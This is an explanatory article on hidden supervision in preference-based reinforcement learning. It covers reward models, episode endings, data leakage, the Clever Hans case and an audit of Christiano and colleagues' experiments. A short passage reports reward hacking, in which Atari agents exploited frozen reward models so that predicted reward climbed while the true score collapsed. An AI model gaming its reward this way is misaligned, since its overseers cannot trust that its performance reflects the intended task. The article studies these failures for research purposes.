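# Hidden supervision in training environments: checking whether an agent learned from feedback

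## What it means to learn from feedback, and how an environment can interfere

Hidden supervision is information about a task that reaches a learning program by some route other than the feedback its trainers meant it to learn from. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It matters most in experiments that aim to show that people can teach a program a task purely by judging its behaviour. If the training environment contains part of the answer, good final performance shows that the program learned the task, but not whether it learned it from the feedback.

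### Agents, episodes and returns

In a simple example, a cart on a short track has a hinged pole on top, which falls over unless the cart keeps moving under it. The program that steers the cart is the agent, and the cart, pole, track and simulated physics are its environment. At each small time step, the agent receives an observation (here the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and how fast it is changing) and sends back an action, a push to the left or right. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers.

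In the ordinary version of the task, the designer also writes a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action, such as 1 for every step on which the pole is still up. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task, and training searches for a policy whose return is as high as possible. Researchers often discount the sum by multiplying the reward t steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. With γ at 0.995, an agent that keeps the pole up for 20 steps gets a return of about 19, and one that keeps it up for 200 steps gets about 127.

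An episode can end in two ways. Termination is an ending that the agent causes, for example by letting the pole lean more than 12 degrees or running the cart off the track. Truncation is an ending at a time limit, such as 200 steps, however well the agent is doing. After either one, the simulator resets the cart to the middle with the pole nearly upright, and the next episode begins. The task has a variable horizon when termination is on, and a fixed horizon when the designer turns it off, because every episode then lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does.

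### Learning from comparisons

It is easy to write a reward for balancing a pole, but hard to write one for most things that people want done. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is not clear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensors. Instead of writing a reward, they asked people to compare examples of an agent's behavior.

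The agent starts out acting more or less at random. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of the agent's behaviour and shows a person two of them. The person picks one clip, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". The system discards the pairs marked "can't tell" and stores the rest. A typical answer took three to five seconds. One task in the paper involved a pole on a cart. Contractors were told that the pole should point roughly up, and that they would see many ties, where the pole had already fallen, and many undecidable pairs, where it had left the screen.

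A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes an observation and an action and outputs a number that estimates how good that moment is. The policy then trains on those numbers as it would on a written reward. Several processes run at the same time: the improving policy produces new clips, people compare some of them, the reward model updates, and the policy trains on the updated numbers.

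What connects a person's choice to a number is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Elo ratings in chess rest on a similar idea. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

Suppose that each clip has three steps. In clip A the pole sways but stays up, and the reward model outputs 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so R(A) = 1.2. In clip B the pole is tipping over, and the outputs are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, so R(B) = 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31.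 If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger, lowering predicted rewards for moments like those in A and raising them for moments like those in B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps a single mistaken choice from affecting the model too much.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 5 to every predicted reward raises both sums by 15 and leaves the probability at 0.73. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine whether an ordinary moment is worth +5 or −5. Experimenters have to set the level by convention, and Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero. This choice is harmless when the horizon is fixed, because a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, but not when the agent can affect how long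 an episode lasts.

The method used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 human comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single training run, so the match on the robotics tasks is rough.

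Learning from human comparisons is attractive because it needs little feedback, but this is also a reason to check the environment for other sources of supervision. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that such comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. An environment could therefore give the agent as much information as the human feedback does without giving it very much.

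### Scoring against a known reward

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, and they could check whether it had learned the right thing only by watching the video. To check numerically, researchers use benchmarks that already have a reward. They withhold this true reward from the agent, which learns from comparisons instead, and then use it to score the result. Atari games suit this purpose well because each has a definite score.

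When the true reward is known, a program called a synthetic oracle can also replace the human labeller. It adds up the true reward in each of the two clips and picks the clip with the larger sum. Ibarz and colleagues used an oracle in most of their experiments because it answers at once and costs almost nothing, but its judgments can differ from a person's. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, human labellers penalized the agent for dying, while the game score does not. On a walking robot called Ant, human feedback clearly beat the oracle, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Results with an oracle are therefore good evidence about the algorithm but weaker evidence about what people can teach.

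Borrowed benchmarks can also reveal the task to the agent when the reward signal is withheld. Their designers built them for agents that receive the reward, so they had no reason to hide the task. For example, a game might show the score on the screen, and a robot simulation might end the episode when the robot falls.

### Hidden supervision channels

Many environments end an episode when the agent dies or falls over. Christiano and colleagues noted in an appendix that such rules encode information about the task even when the agent never observes the reward. They called this a "subtle source of supervision" that could confound an attempt to learn from human preferences only, and they altered their environments to remove it. The appendix gives no measurement of how much the endings had contributed.

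Data analysts call this kind of accident leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the prediction target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts behavioural scores from brain scans. If one twin is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can do well on the second twin by using what it learned about the first. The test accuracy then overstates how well the model would do on people from families not in the training data.

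Such errors are common and hard for readers to detect. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) compiles reports of them from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. It also re-examines research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models beat decades-old statistical ones. All of those claims failed to reproduce because of leakage, and readers could not have caught any of the errors from the papers alone.

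The definition carries over to reinforcement learning if we replace the prediction target with the intended task and the legitimate data with the declared feedback, which is the signal that the experimenters say the agent learned from. A hidden supervision channel is then any route other than the declared feedback by which information about the intended task reaches the learner.

Information about the task is only part of the information about the environment. The agent has to discover how the cart responds to a push. That is fine, because the physics is the same whether the trainer wants the pole up or down. The 12-degree rule does carry information about the task, because a designer who wanted the pole down would have chosen a different rule. A rough test for such information is to show a stranger recordings of an untrained agent, including everything the learner receives except the feedback,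 and ask what the task is. If the stranger can do better than a guess, a channel is probably open. The stranger also knows things about poles that the agent does not, so the test may flag channels the agent could not use. Even when a channel is open, it takes an experiment to find out whether a given learner used it.

In this definition, whether feedback is "declared" depends on what researchers say the agent learns from. Ibarz and colleagues reported giving their agents recordings of expert human play as well as comparisons, so the recordings were declared feedback. The same recordings would be a hidden channel if the researchers had claimed that the agents learned from comparisons alone.

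Leakage in data analysis can occur through the features a model reads or the examples it learns from, a distinction that *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) traces to Kaufman and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, task information can similarly leak through what the agent observes or through which experiences it gets, which can depend on episode endings, restarts and stored data.

The analogy with leakage fails in one respect. Leakage usually makes the test score overstate how well the model will do on new data, while hidden supervision can leave the score accurate. The agent can reliably balance the pole, but the explanation that it learned to do so from feedback is wrong. The error shows up only when somebody relies on that explanation and gives the same kind of feedback in an environment without the built-in help. Tasks for which nobody has written a reward are likely to lack this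 help, and the method is meant for those tasks.

### Reward hacking and irrelevant features

Two other failures are easy to confuse with hidden supervision. The first is reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward it is given. Ibarz and colleagues deliberately produced it by taking reward models from successful runs, freezing them so that no new comparisons could correct them, and training new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. When comparisons kept arriving during training, the problem did not persist, because the annotator could mark down the exploit soon after it appeared.

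Scoring an agent against the true reward is a good defence against reward hacking, because anyone with access to both the predicted and true rewards can plot the gap between them. It doesn't protect against hidden supervision, which raises the true score and leaves no such gap.

The other failure is in the reward model, which can learn to rely on something in the clips that has nothing to do with the task. For example, if the pole happened to stay up more often in the early clips when the cart was on the left half of the track, people would choose the clips with the upright pole, and the reward model might learn to reward being on the left. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) describes such shortcuts, which researchers have found in language processing, image processing and medical data. A possible case from reinforcement learning is the agent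 that Christiano and colleagues trained to keep level with other cars in the driving game *Enduro*. It "gets confused by changes in background", though the paper does not establish whether the policy or the reward model caused this.

With a shortcut of this kind, the declared feedback was the reward model's only source, but the model learned the wrong thing from it, and behaviour suffers as soon as the coincidence ends. If the feature were instead a score counter in the corner of the clip, relying on it would be hidden supervision, because the counter does track the task and the reward model would be getting the answer from the screen.

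### Clever Hans

The best-known historical case is a stallion called Hans. In Berlin in 1904, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was exhibiting Hans, who seemed to read, spell, do sums and name musical notes, mostly by tapping out answers with a hoof. A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to run experiments (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). In *Clever Hans* (English edition, 1911), Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both.

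| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was getting the answers from people, so Pfungst next tested which sense the horse used. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, and 6% in the 35 where he certainly could not.

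The cue was a slight movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Everyone did this involuntarily, including von Osten. Pfungst confirmed it by giving the signals deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. The horse never knew beforehand which tap would be the last. Hans did learn to watch heads, and he could do it accurately from as far as three and a half metres. But the declared source of his skill was von Osten's arithmetic lessons, while the answers were reaching him through the signal that ended each attempt.

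Von Osten believed that Hans relied on hearing, and he had tested this himself. In his demonstrations, the horse failed in 19 of 20 trials with sound supposedly blocked and succeeded in all 28 with sound let through. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers even with his hearing supposedly blocked. Von Osten had varied a cue that Hans did not depend on, and Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

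An earlier, smaller pair of blinders let Hans peer round the edge, so in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight. Counted that way, Hans was right about 53% of the time when he supposedly could not see, so a partly blocked channel looked like proof that the channel did not matter. Pfungst suspected that tests of this sort lay behind a report in the *Berliner Tageblatt* that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on.

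## Stating the claim and listing every route for task information

Von Osten tested hearing, the sense he believed Hans relied on, and so missed the one the horse was using. An auditor of a training environment can avoid this mistake by writing down, before running anything, what the researchers claim the agent learned from, and then listing everything that the environment and the experimenters supplied. Any item that carries information about the task but is missing from the claim is a candidate for testing.

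### Writing the claim as a sentence

The claim should name the task and every source from which the agent may learn what the task is. Small differences in wording can change the claim. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as solving tasks "without access to the reward function". In their appendix, they make the stronger claim that after their changes to the environments "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do". An agent that never saw the score but received a signal whenever it lost a life would fit only the first description.

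For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the stronger claim is roughly that the agent learned to move to the right from 700 comparisons of 1.5-second clips, made by contractors who had read a short description of the task, and had no other information about which behaviour the trainers wanted. The claim includes the description because the contractors did not choose the goal themselves.

Runs with a synthetic oracle need a different claim, one that names the true reward, delivered as choices between clips, as the permitted source. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle makes the reward "indirectly available to the agent". Such a run can't show that the agent learned without reward information, but it can show how little the method needs.

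Some claims are modest enough that hidden supervision does not undermine them. If an engineer claims only that the finished robot walks, a rule that ends episodes when the robot falls is a useful part of the design.

### Going through the interface

At each step, an environment usually returns more than an observation to the learning program. In a common convention, described in the PyTorchRL documentation, it returns the observation, the reward, a "done" flag that marks the end of an episode, and an "info" dictionary of diagnostic data "helpful for debugging, and sometimes learning". If only the reward is withheld, the program still receives the observation, the flag and the dictionary.

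The auditor checks whether each item can reach the policy, the reward model or the human labeller. The policy here includes the procedure that updates it, because some signals affect training without entering the policy network. It matters which of these receives the information. A labeller who sees the pole fall and marks the clip as worse passes that information through the declared feedback. But if the update procedure receives the same fall as a "done" flag, the information has bypassed the labeller.

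**Observations.** The policy and the reward model often receive the same observations, while the labeller watches a video that may show more or less. In Gym, a library of standard environments, Hopper's observations include its horizontal speed, and its true reward depends on forward movement. The speed reading is not a leak, because it doesn't indicate which direction is better, and an agent learning to hop backwards would need it just as much. A score counter can leak the task, because a reward model that sees it may need only a few comparisons to learn that people prefer clips in which the score rises.

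**The end-of-episode flag.** When this flag arrives, the update procedure stops counting later rewards, which can make ending an episode attractive or unattractive regardless of what the labellers wanted. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, warns that performance is "spuriously high" where such a bias matches the task. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* discusses a design in which the environment returns a discount factor instead of "done". A discount of zero then has the same effect as the flag, and an auditor who searches the code for "done" will miss it.

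**Auxiliary fields.** In an Atari game, "info" may hold the number of lives left. This is harmless unless the training code uses it, so the auditor has to check whether it does. The Farama Foundation's *Misc Wrappers* warns that with one tool that resets episodes automatically, the program receives the first observation of the new episode when the old one ends, and the last observation of the old episode moves into "info". A researcher who deletes the flag that marks the end of an episode may therefore leave a second sign of it in "info".

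**Resets.** Even without a flag marking the end of an episode, the agent observes what happens next. If a robot that falls is put back on its feet at the starting line, the policy can learn from that change. Starting positions may also carry information, for instance if episodes begin close to the goal.

**The action set.** An Atari joystick allows 18 actions. According to Gym's *Atari* page, the default set for a game is usually much smaller because most of the 18 have no effect, and users of the Farama Foundation's current version still have to request the full set. Removing actions that do nothing gives the agent information about the environment, but removing working actions that would lower the score would give it information about the task. Ibarz and colleagues used all 18 actions, while Christiano and colleagues do not state which set they used.

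**Episode length.** If episodes vary in length, the length may depend on something the designer cared about. Fixing the horizon removes this dependence. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls this "common practice" in preference learning, and suggests that researchers may do it partly because a standard preference model performs poorly in variable-horizon tasks that lack absorbing states (notional states that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves). A fixed horizon therefore does not prove that researchers were guarding against hidden supervision. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also fixed the horizon, modifying a game about landing a spacecraft so that every episode lasts 250 steps.

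Fixing the horizon is a choice about the task. If an agent lands after 100 steps of a 250-step episode, someone has to decide how to reward the remaining 150 steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) advises researchers who force a fixed horizon to explain how it biases which policies count as optimal.

**Initial data and demonstrations.** For each game, Ibarz and colleagues had three to nine recorded episodes of an expert game tester playing. They trained the policy on these before its main training began and kept them in its memory throughout. In some runs they also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and labelling the expert's as better. With the largest feedback schedule, this added 1,000 comparisons to the 6,800 the annotator supplied.

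Describing those runs as "learning from 6,800 comparisons" would leave out the recordings and the automatic labels. The recordings made a large difference in some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents that had comparisons but no recordings made no progress.

**Experimenters' choices.** Researchers choose the learning algorithm's settings, when to stop training and which runs to report. If they look at the true reward to make these choices, information about the task enters through those choices. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that some researchers have optimised their settings separately for each Atari game, and recommends choosing settings on one group of games and testing on another.

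### When a person's decision to stop is the feedback

In some claims, the declared feedback is the end of an episode. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that an outside observer may stop at any time, as a passenger might stop a self-driving car. The agent receives an ordinary reward for its work and has to infer from the stops what the observer dislikes.

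In their model, every action has a cost that the agent cannot see. The costs accumulate, and the probability of a stop at a given step is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − b)))

where C is the total cost so far and b is a constant. If b is 4, the probability is about 2% while C is zero and reaches 50% when C is 4. After a stop the agent earns nothing more in that episode. The steps at which nobody intervenes are informative as well, because they are evidence that the cost is still low.

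Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the idea in a driving game that rewards the agent for overtaking. In one experiment, the imagined passenger disliked coins lying on the road. The agent could see the coins, but only the stops could teach it to avoid them. For another experiment, five people watched recordings and stopped the car in situations of "continual discomfort". The researchers used the resulting 512 examples to train a model that stopped the car during the agent's training. Their method earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 4.9 for a standard algorithm that ignored the stops. When they also penalised the agent for its estimated costs, their method earned 11.8.

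Removing end-of-episode signals from this experiment would remove the feedback the agent is meant to learn from, so the auditor instead looks for endings that the passenger did not cause. If the game also ended whenever the car crashed, the agent could learn from those endings while the passenger got the credit. A precise claim would also include the fact that a model of five people's judgments produced the stops during training.

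### Auditing Christiano and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues make a good test case because they looked for hidden supervision and described what they changed. The standard robot tasks they used ended an episode when certain measurements left a prescribed range, for example when the robot fell. They replaced this rule with a penalty for leaving the range, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. The old rule overlapped heavily with the task. For example, Gym's reward for Hopper includes 1 point for every step on which the robot is still "alive".

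For Atari, they report withholding both life-loss and end-of-episode signals, so that play is one continuous episode from the agent's side. But the games still reset to the opening screen after the last life, and both the policy and the reward model receive the images that show this.

They also put a black rectangle over the score in all seven games, because the agent could in theory easily infer the reward from it. They hid the count of enemy ships in the shooting game *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro* as well. Both displays are close substitutes for a score, since the player has to destroy the ships in *BeamRider* and overtake other cars in *Enduro*. The policy and the reward model took the same images as input, so the rectangles hid this information from both.

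When the oracle gave the feedback, Christiano and colleagues also replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except *Pong*. They do not explain the exception, but it is probably because a game of *Pong* ends when either side reaches 21 points, so an ending may follow a win or a loss. The penalty is declared feedback because it reaches the agent through comparisons. It also makes the oracle's answers reflect somebody's judgment that ending the game is bad, in addition to the game score. Anyone who claims that the agent recovered the score from comparisons alone should mention the penalty.

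Ibarz and colleagues used the same arrangement: a blank score, no life-loss or end signals, and a penalty from the oracle except in *Pong*. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface for air, their agents never learned to surface in any of the set-ups. The researchers attribute this to the missing episode boundaries, because the small penalty for the end of a game mattered less than the extra enemies an agent could shoot by staying down. If they are right, ordinary episode endings would have taught the agent something that the feedback did not. They report no run with the boundaries restored, so their explanation is plausible but not backed by a measurement.

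They also discovered by accident that the area blanked to hide the score must line up in the expert recordings and the agent's own images. A slight misalignment reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

The original robot rewards penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues also removed these penalties from the true reward, because a person watching a video can't see torque. This change closes no channel and teaches the agent nothing extra, but the final score now measures something closer to what the labellers could judge.

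The labellers received written instructions. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The instructions for *BeamRider* described shooting enemy ships as good and getting shot as very bad. For every game, a clip that showed the agent dying was "definitely bad", while a clip that began after the death counted as average play. The labellers therefore supplied information about dying that Christiano and colleagues had tried to keep out of the interface. Labellers are the permitted route for task information, so the claim still holds if it mentions the instructions.

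The inventory also includes who gave the feedback and where the algorithm's settings came from. For two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short, which matters for any claim about teaching by non-experts. Most of the settings came from earlier work on tasks with rewards. The exception was the entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to vary its actions. It was a tenth as large for the Swimmer robot as for the others, and Christiano and colleagues do not say how they chose that value.

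### What the appendices leave unsettled

Christiano and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the channel they set out to close. In Appendix A, they say that they do not send life-loss or episode-end signals to the agent. But in Appendix A.2, they say that they used standard Atari wrappers (layers of software between the game and the agent), including "life loss ending an episode (but not resetting the environment)".

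There are several ways to reconcile the two passages. The list may describe the usual package, part of which the researchers overrode. The wrapper may have been active only in the comparison runs that trained on the true reward. Or it may have stayed on in the feedback runs and given the agent a signal at each lost life. Appendix A explicitly states the purpose of the change, which makes an oversight less likely but does not rule one out.

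Even if the wrapper stayed on, its effect is hard to predict. Machado and colleagues trace the practice of ending training episodes at each lost life to work from 2015. They write that it could teach an agent to avoid death, but that later researchers found it could also harm performance. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly to use as little game-specific information as possible.

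The account by Ibarz and colleagues is unclear in a similar way. Their list of wrappers omits the life-loss item, and they too report withholding the signals. Yet they write, in describing the algorithm, that each stored experience has a fixed discount factor "except 0 at end of an episode". A zero there would make the update ignore everything afterwards, just as an end flag does.

This may be harmless, because they also describe each block of 100,000 training steps as "effectively one long episode", and a zero at the end of such a block would carry no information about the task. The phrase may just describe the algorithm in its general form. But it could also apply to the expert recordings, which contain complete games with real endings. In that case, the zeros would carry some information into the runs that used recordings.

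Released code might settle such questions, but the public documentation doesn't. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced RL-Teacher, an implementation of the method, but does not mention Atari. The readme of *rl-teacher* gives examples with simulated robots and refers Atari users to a separate project by one of its contributors. An independent reproduction, *Learning from human preferences*, covers *Pong* and *Enduro*, but its readme doesn't mention end signals or score blanking, and how it handles them would not be evidence about the original runs. An auditor would need the configuration of those runs, or an answer from the people who did them. Nobody has shown that a leak occurred, so the right entry for now is "unclear".

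A smaller gap is that Christiano and colleagues do not say whether the score was also blacked out in the labellers' clips. If it was visible, labellers could have judged by the score instead of the play. Their choices would still be human feedback, but weaker evidence that people can judge play by watching it. The appendix also does not mention displays of remaining lives, which may or may not have been inside the blacked-out area.

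The table below sets out the inventory for the claim that the agent learned what to do only from comparisons.

| Item | Who could receive it | What Christiano and colleagues report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, *BeamRider* enemy count, *Enduro* speedometer | Policy, reward model, labeller | Blacked them out in the agent's images | Closed for policy and reward model; unclear for labellers |
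| Displays of remaining lives | Policy, reward model, labeller | No mention | Unclear |
| Life-loss and end-of-episode signals | Policy, through its updates | Removed early endings for robots; withheld signals in Atari, but list a conflicting wrapper | Closed for robots; unclear for Atari |
| Auxiliary fields | Any component whose code uses them | No description | Unclear |
| Resets | Policy and reward model, through observations; labeller, through clips | Kept real resets in Atari | Open |
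| Action set | Policy | Do not state which Atari set they used | Unclear, probably minor |
| Episode length | Policy, through its updates | Removed all variable-length episodes | Closed, subject to the wrapper question |
| Initial data | Labeller, then reward model | Began with comparisons of clips from an untrained policy | Declared |
| Demonstrations | Policy, reward model | Used none | Absent |
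| Oracle's penalty for episode ends | Reward model, through comparisons | Added it in all Atari games except *Pong* | Declared, but goes beyond the game score |
| Torque penalty | Oracle and final score | Removed it from the robot rewards | Changes the yardstick only |
| Written instructions, five minutes of play | Labeller | Gave instructions for every task; required play for Atari | Declared |
| Algorithm settings | Policy, reward model | Took most from earlier work; adjusted the entropy bonus | Unclear how they chose it |

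## How the end of an episode gives the task away

The signal that ends an episode can teach an agent much of a task, even though it contains no score or judgement, because the rewards stop when the episode does. An agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if its rewards are mostly positive, or by ending it sooner if they are mostly negative.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot detect a constant c added to every predicted reward, so they do not settle whether the agent's rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative. The constant does change the return, however. For an episode of T steps, without discounting,

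new return = old return + c × T

With discounting, the added term is c × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ), which also grows with T when c is positive. If T depends on what the agent does, the constant can therefore change how the policies rank.

In a cart-and-pole task with a limit of 200 steps, one policy balances the pole until the limit. Another lets it fall, and the episode ends after five steps with the pole upright and five with it leaning. The table gives both policies' returns under three reward models. The last column shows the return the second policy would get if the episode continued to 200 steps and every step with the pole down counted as leaning.

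| What labellers preferred | Reward, upright | Reward, leaning | Balancing, 200 steps | Falling, ends after 10 steps | Falling, runs to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | +0.3 | −0.2 | 60 | 0.5 | −37.5 |
| Upright | −0.1 | −0.6 | −20 | −3.5 | −117.5 |
| Leaning | +0.1 | +0.6 | 20 | 3.5 | 117.5 |

The top two reward models differ only by a constant of 0.4, so they fit the labellers' answers equally well. But when episodes can end early, the agent balances the pole under one and drops it as fast as possible under the other. In the bottom row, the labellers got every answer backwards, and the agent still balances the pole. With a fixed horizon, the agent does what the labellers asked in all three rows, including dropping the pole in the bottom row.

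For a task with a goal, negative rewards help instead. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor 20 steps from a goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The labellers correctly prefer steps towards the goal, and the reward model scores them 0.3 higher than steps away from it. If the two rewards are 0.3 and 0, walking straight to the goal earns 6, while pacing until the 200-step limit earns 30. Subtracting 0.4 from both rewards changes the totals to −2 for walking and −50 for pacing.

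Setting the reward model's average output to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, also chooses a value for c. An advantage is that a model that has learned nothing and outputs the same number everywhere then gives zero reward everywhere, which pulls the agent in neither direction. But once the model distinguishes good steps from bad ones, c depends on which behaviour the experimenters average over, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same. If half the steps in the corridor data lead towards the goal, the rewards become +0.15 and −0.15, so walking earns 3 and pacing earns 0. If only a quarter do, perhaps because the early agent kept bumping into a wall, the rewards become +0.225 and −0.075, so walking earns 4.5 and pacing earns 15.

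### Termination, truncation and the value of the next state

Many algorithms keep an estimate, v, of the return still to come from each state. After every step they move the estimate for the state just left towards a target. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) give the correct target for a task that has no natural time limit:

target = r, if the step terminated the episode

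target = r + γ × v(next state), otherwise, including when a time limit cut the episode off

Ending an episode changes the agent's value targets even when the reward is constant. Suppose that a reward model outputs 0.1 for everything and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A state from which the agent can continue indefinitely is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 10. The target for an ordinary step is 0.1 + 0.99 × 10, which is also 10. If a fall ends the episode, the target for that step is only 0.1. The agent therefore learns to value a fall 9.9 less than an ordinary step, even though nobody has given feedback about falling. If the model outputs −0.1 instead, the agent learns to value a fall 9.9 more than an ordinary step.

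Programs often treat a time limit as a termination too, which Pardo and colleagues call a common mistake. The learner then receives conflicting targets for the same state, depending on whether time ran out there. When they corrected this on Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the limit is part of the task, they recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. Hopper agents with this input learned to dive forward just before the end.

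Even when a program handles time limits correctly, an agent can still get information about the task from how episodes end, and that information may even be clearer. If time limits count as terminations, an agent that balances the pole for 200 steps gets the same ending as one that drops it. If the program separates the two, only the endings that the designer tied to the agent's behaviour cut off future reward.

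### Tasks worth one bit

In some standard benchmarks, episode endings are so informative that the feedback needs to add only one bit, the sign of the reward, according to the documentation of *imitation*, a software library for reward learning and imitation learning. In CartPole, the balancing task, any positive constant reward makes the agent keep the pole up. In MountainCar, where an episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, any negative constant reward makes the agent try to get there quickly.

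One answer to a two-way comparison can carry at most one bit, so 700 comparisons on CartPole might contribute no more information than one ideal answer. A random guess would get the sign of the reward right half the time. The agent still has to discover how to get up the hill, and the sign doesn't help it do that. But reinforcement learning ordinarily involves this kind of discovery, and success at it isn't evidence about the method that supplied the reward.

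The argument is weaker when the task requires much more than the ending can teach. The *imitation* documentation gives the example of a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube, in episodes that end if it falls over. The robot would learn from the ending to stay on its feet, but it would have to learn almost everything else from the feedback. The documentation still asks researchers to disclose such an ending.

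### Reward formulas with a built-in sign

In preference learning, the constant can be positive or negative. In adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods that learn from recordings of an expert, the researcher's choice of reward formula often fixes the sign. These methods train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D.

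Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined three common ways to turn D into a reward. With natural logarithms, the formulas give these values:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Prolong the episode |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | End it early in training, when D is low |

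Survival bias is a learner's built-in tendency to prolong episodes regardless of the feedback, and termination bias is the tendency to end them. The formula −log(1 − D) produces survival bias because it is never negative, so even an action that looks nothing like the expert's gets at least as much reward as stopping. The formula log D produces termination bias. The third formula can be positive or negative, but an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its first rewards are mostly negative and it often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

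Kostrikov and colleagues show how survival bias can defeat good demonstrations in a world with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. A dawdling agent goes from start to middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. Let a be the reward for the step from start to middle, and b the reward for the step from middle to goal. The expert never steps back, so the reward for that step is close to zero. The two returns are then

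expert: a + γb

dawdler: a + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's route earns more only if a < b × (1 − γ²) / γ. When γ is 0.99, a must be less than about 2% of b. But the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step to the middle and 2/3 for the step to the goal, so the rewards, −log(1 − D), are 0.69 for a and 1.10 for b. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison.) That makes a 63% of b, and the dawdler earns 2.44 against the expert's 1.78. The expert's route would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73, far lower than researchers normally use.

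The same bias can make an agent seem to have learned from demonstrations when it has seen none. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action on Hopper, so each step gave a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third as much as the expert and more than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly.

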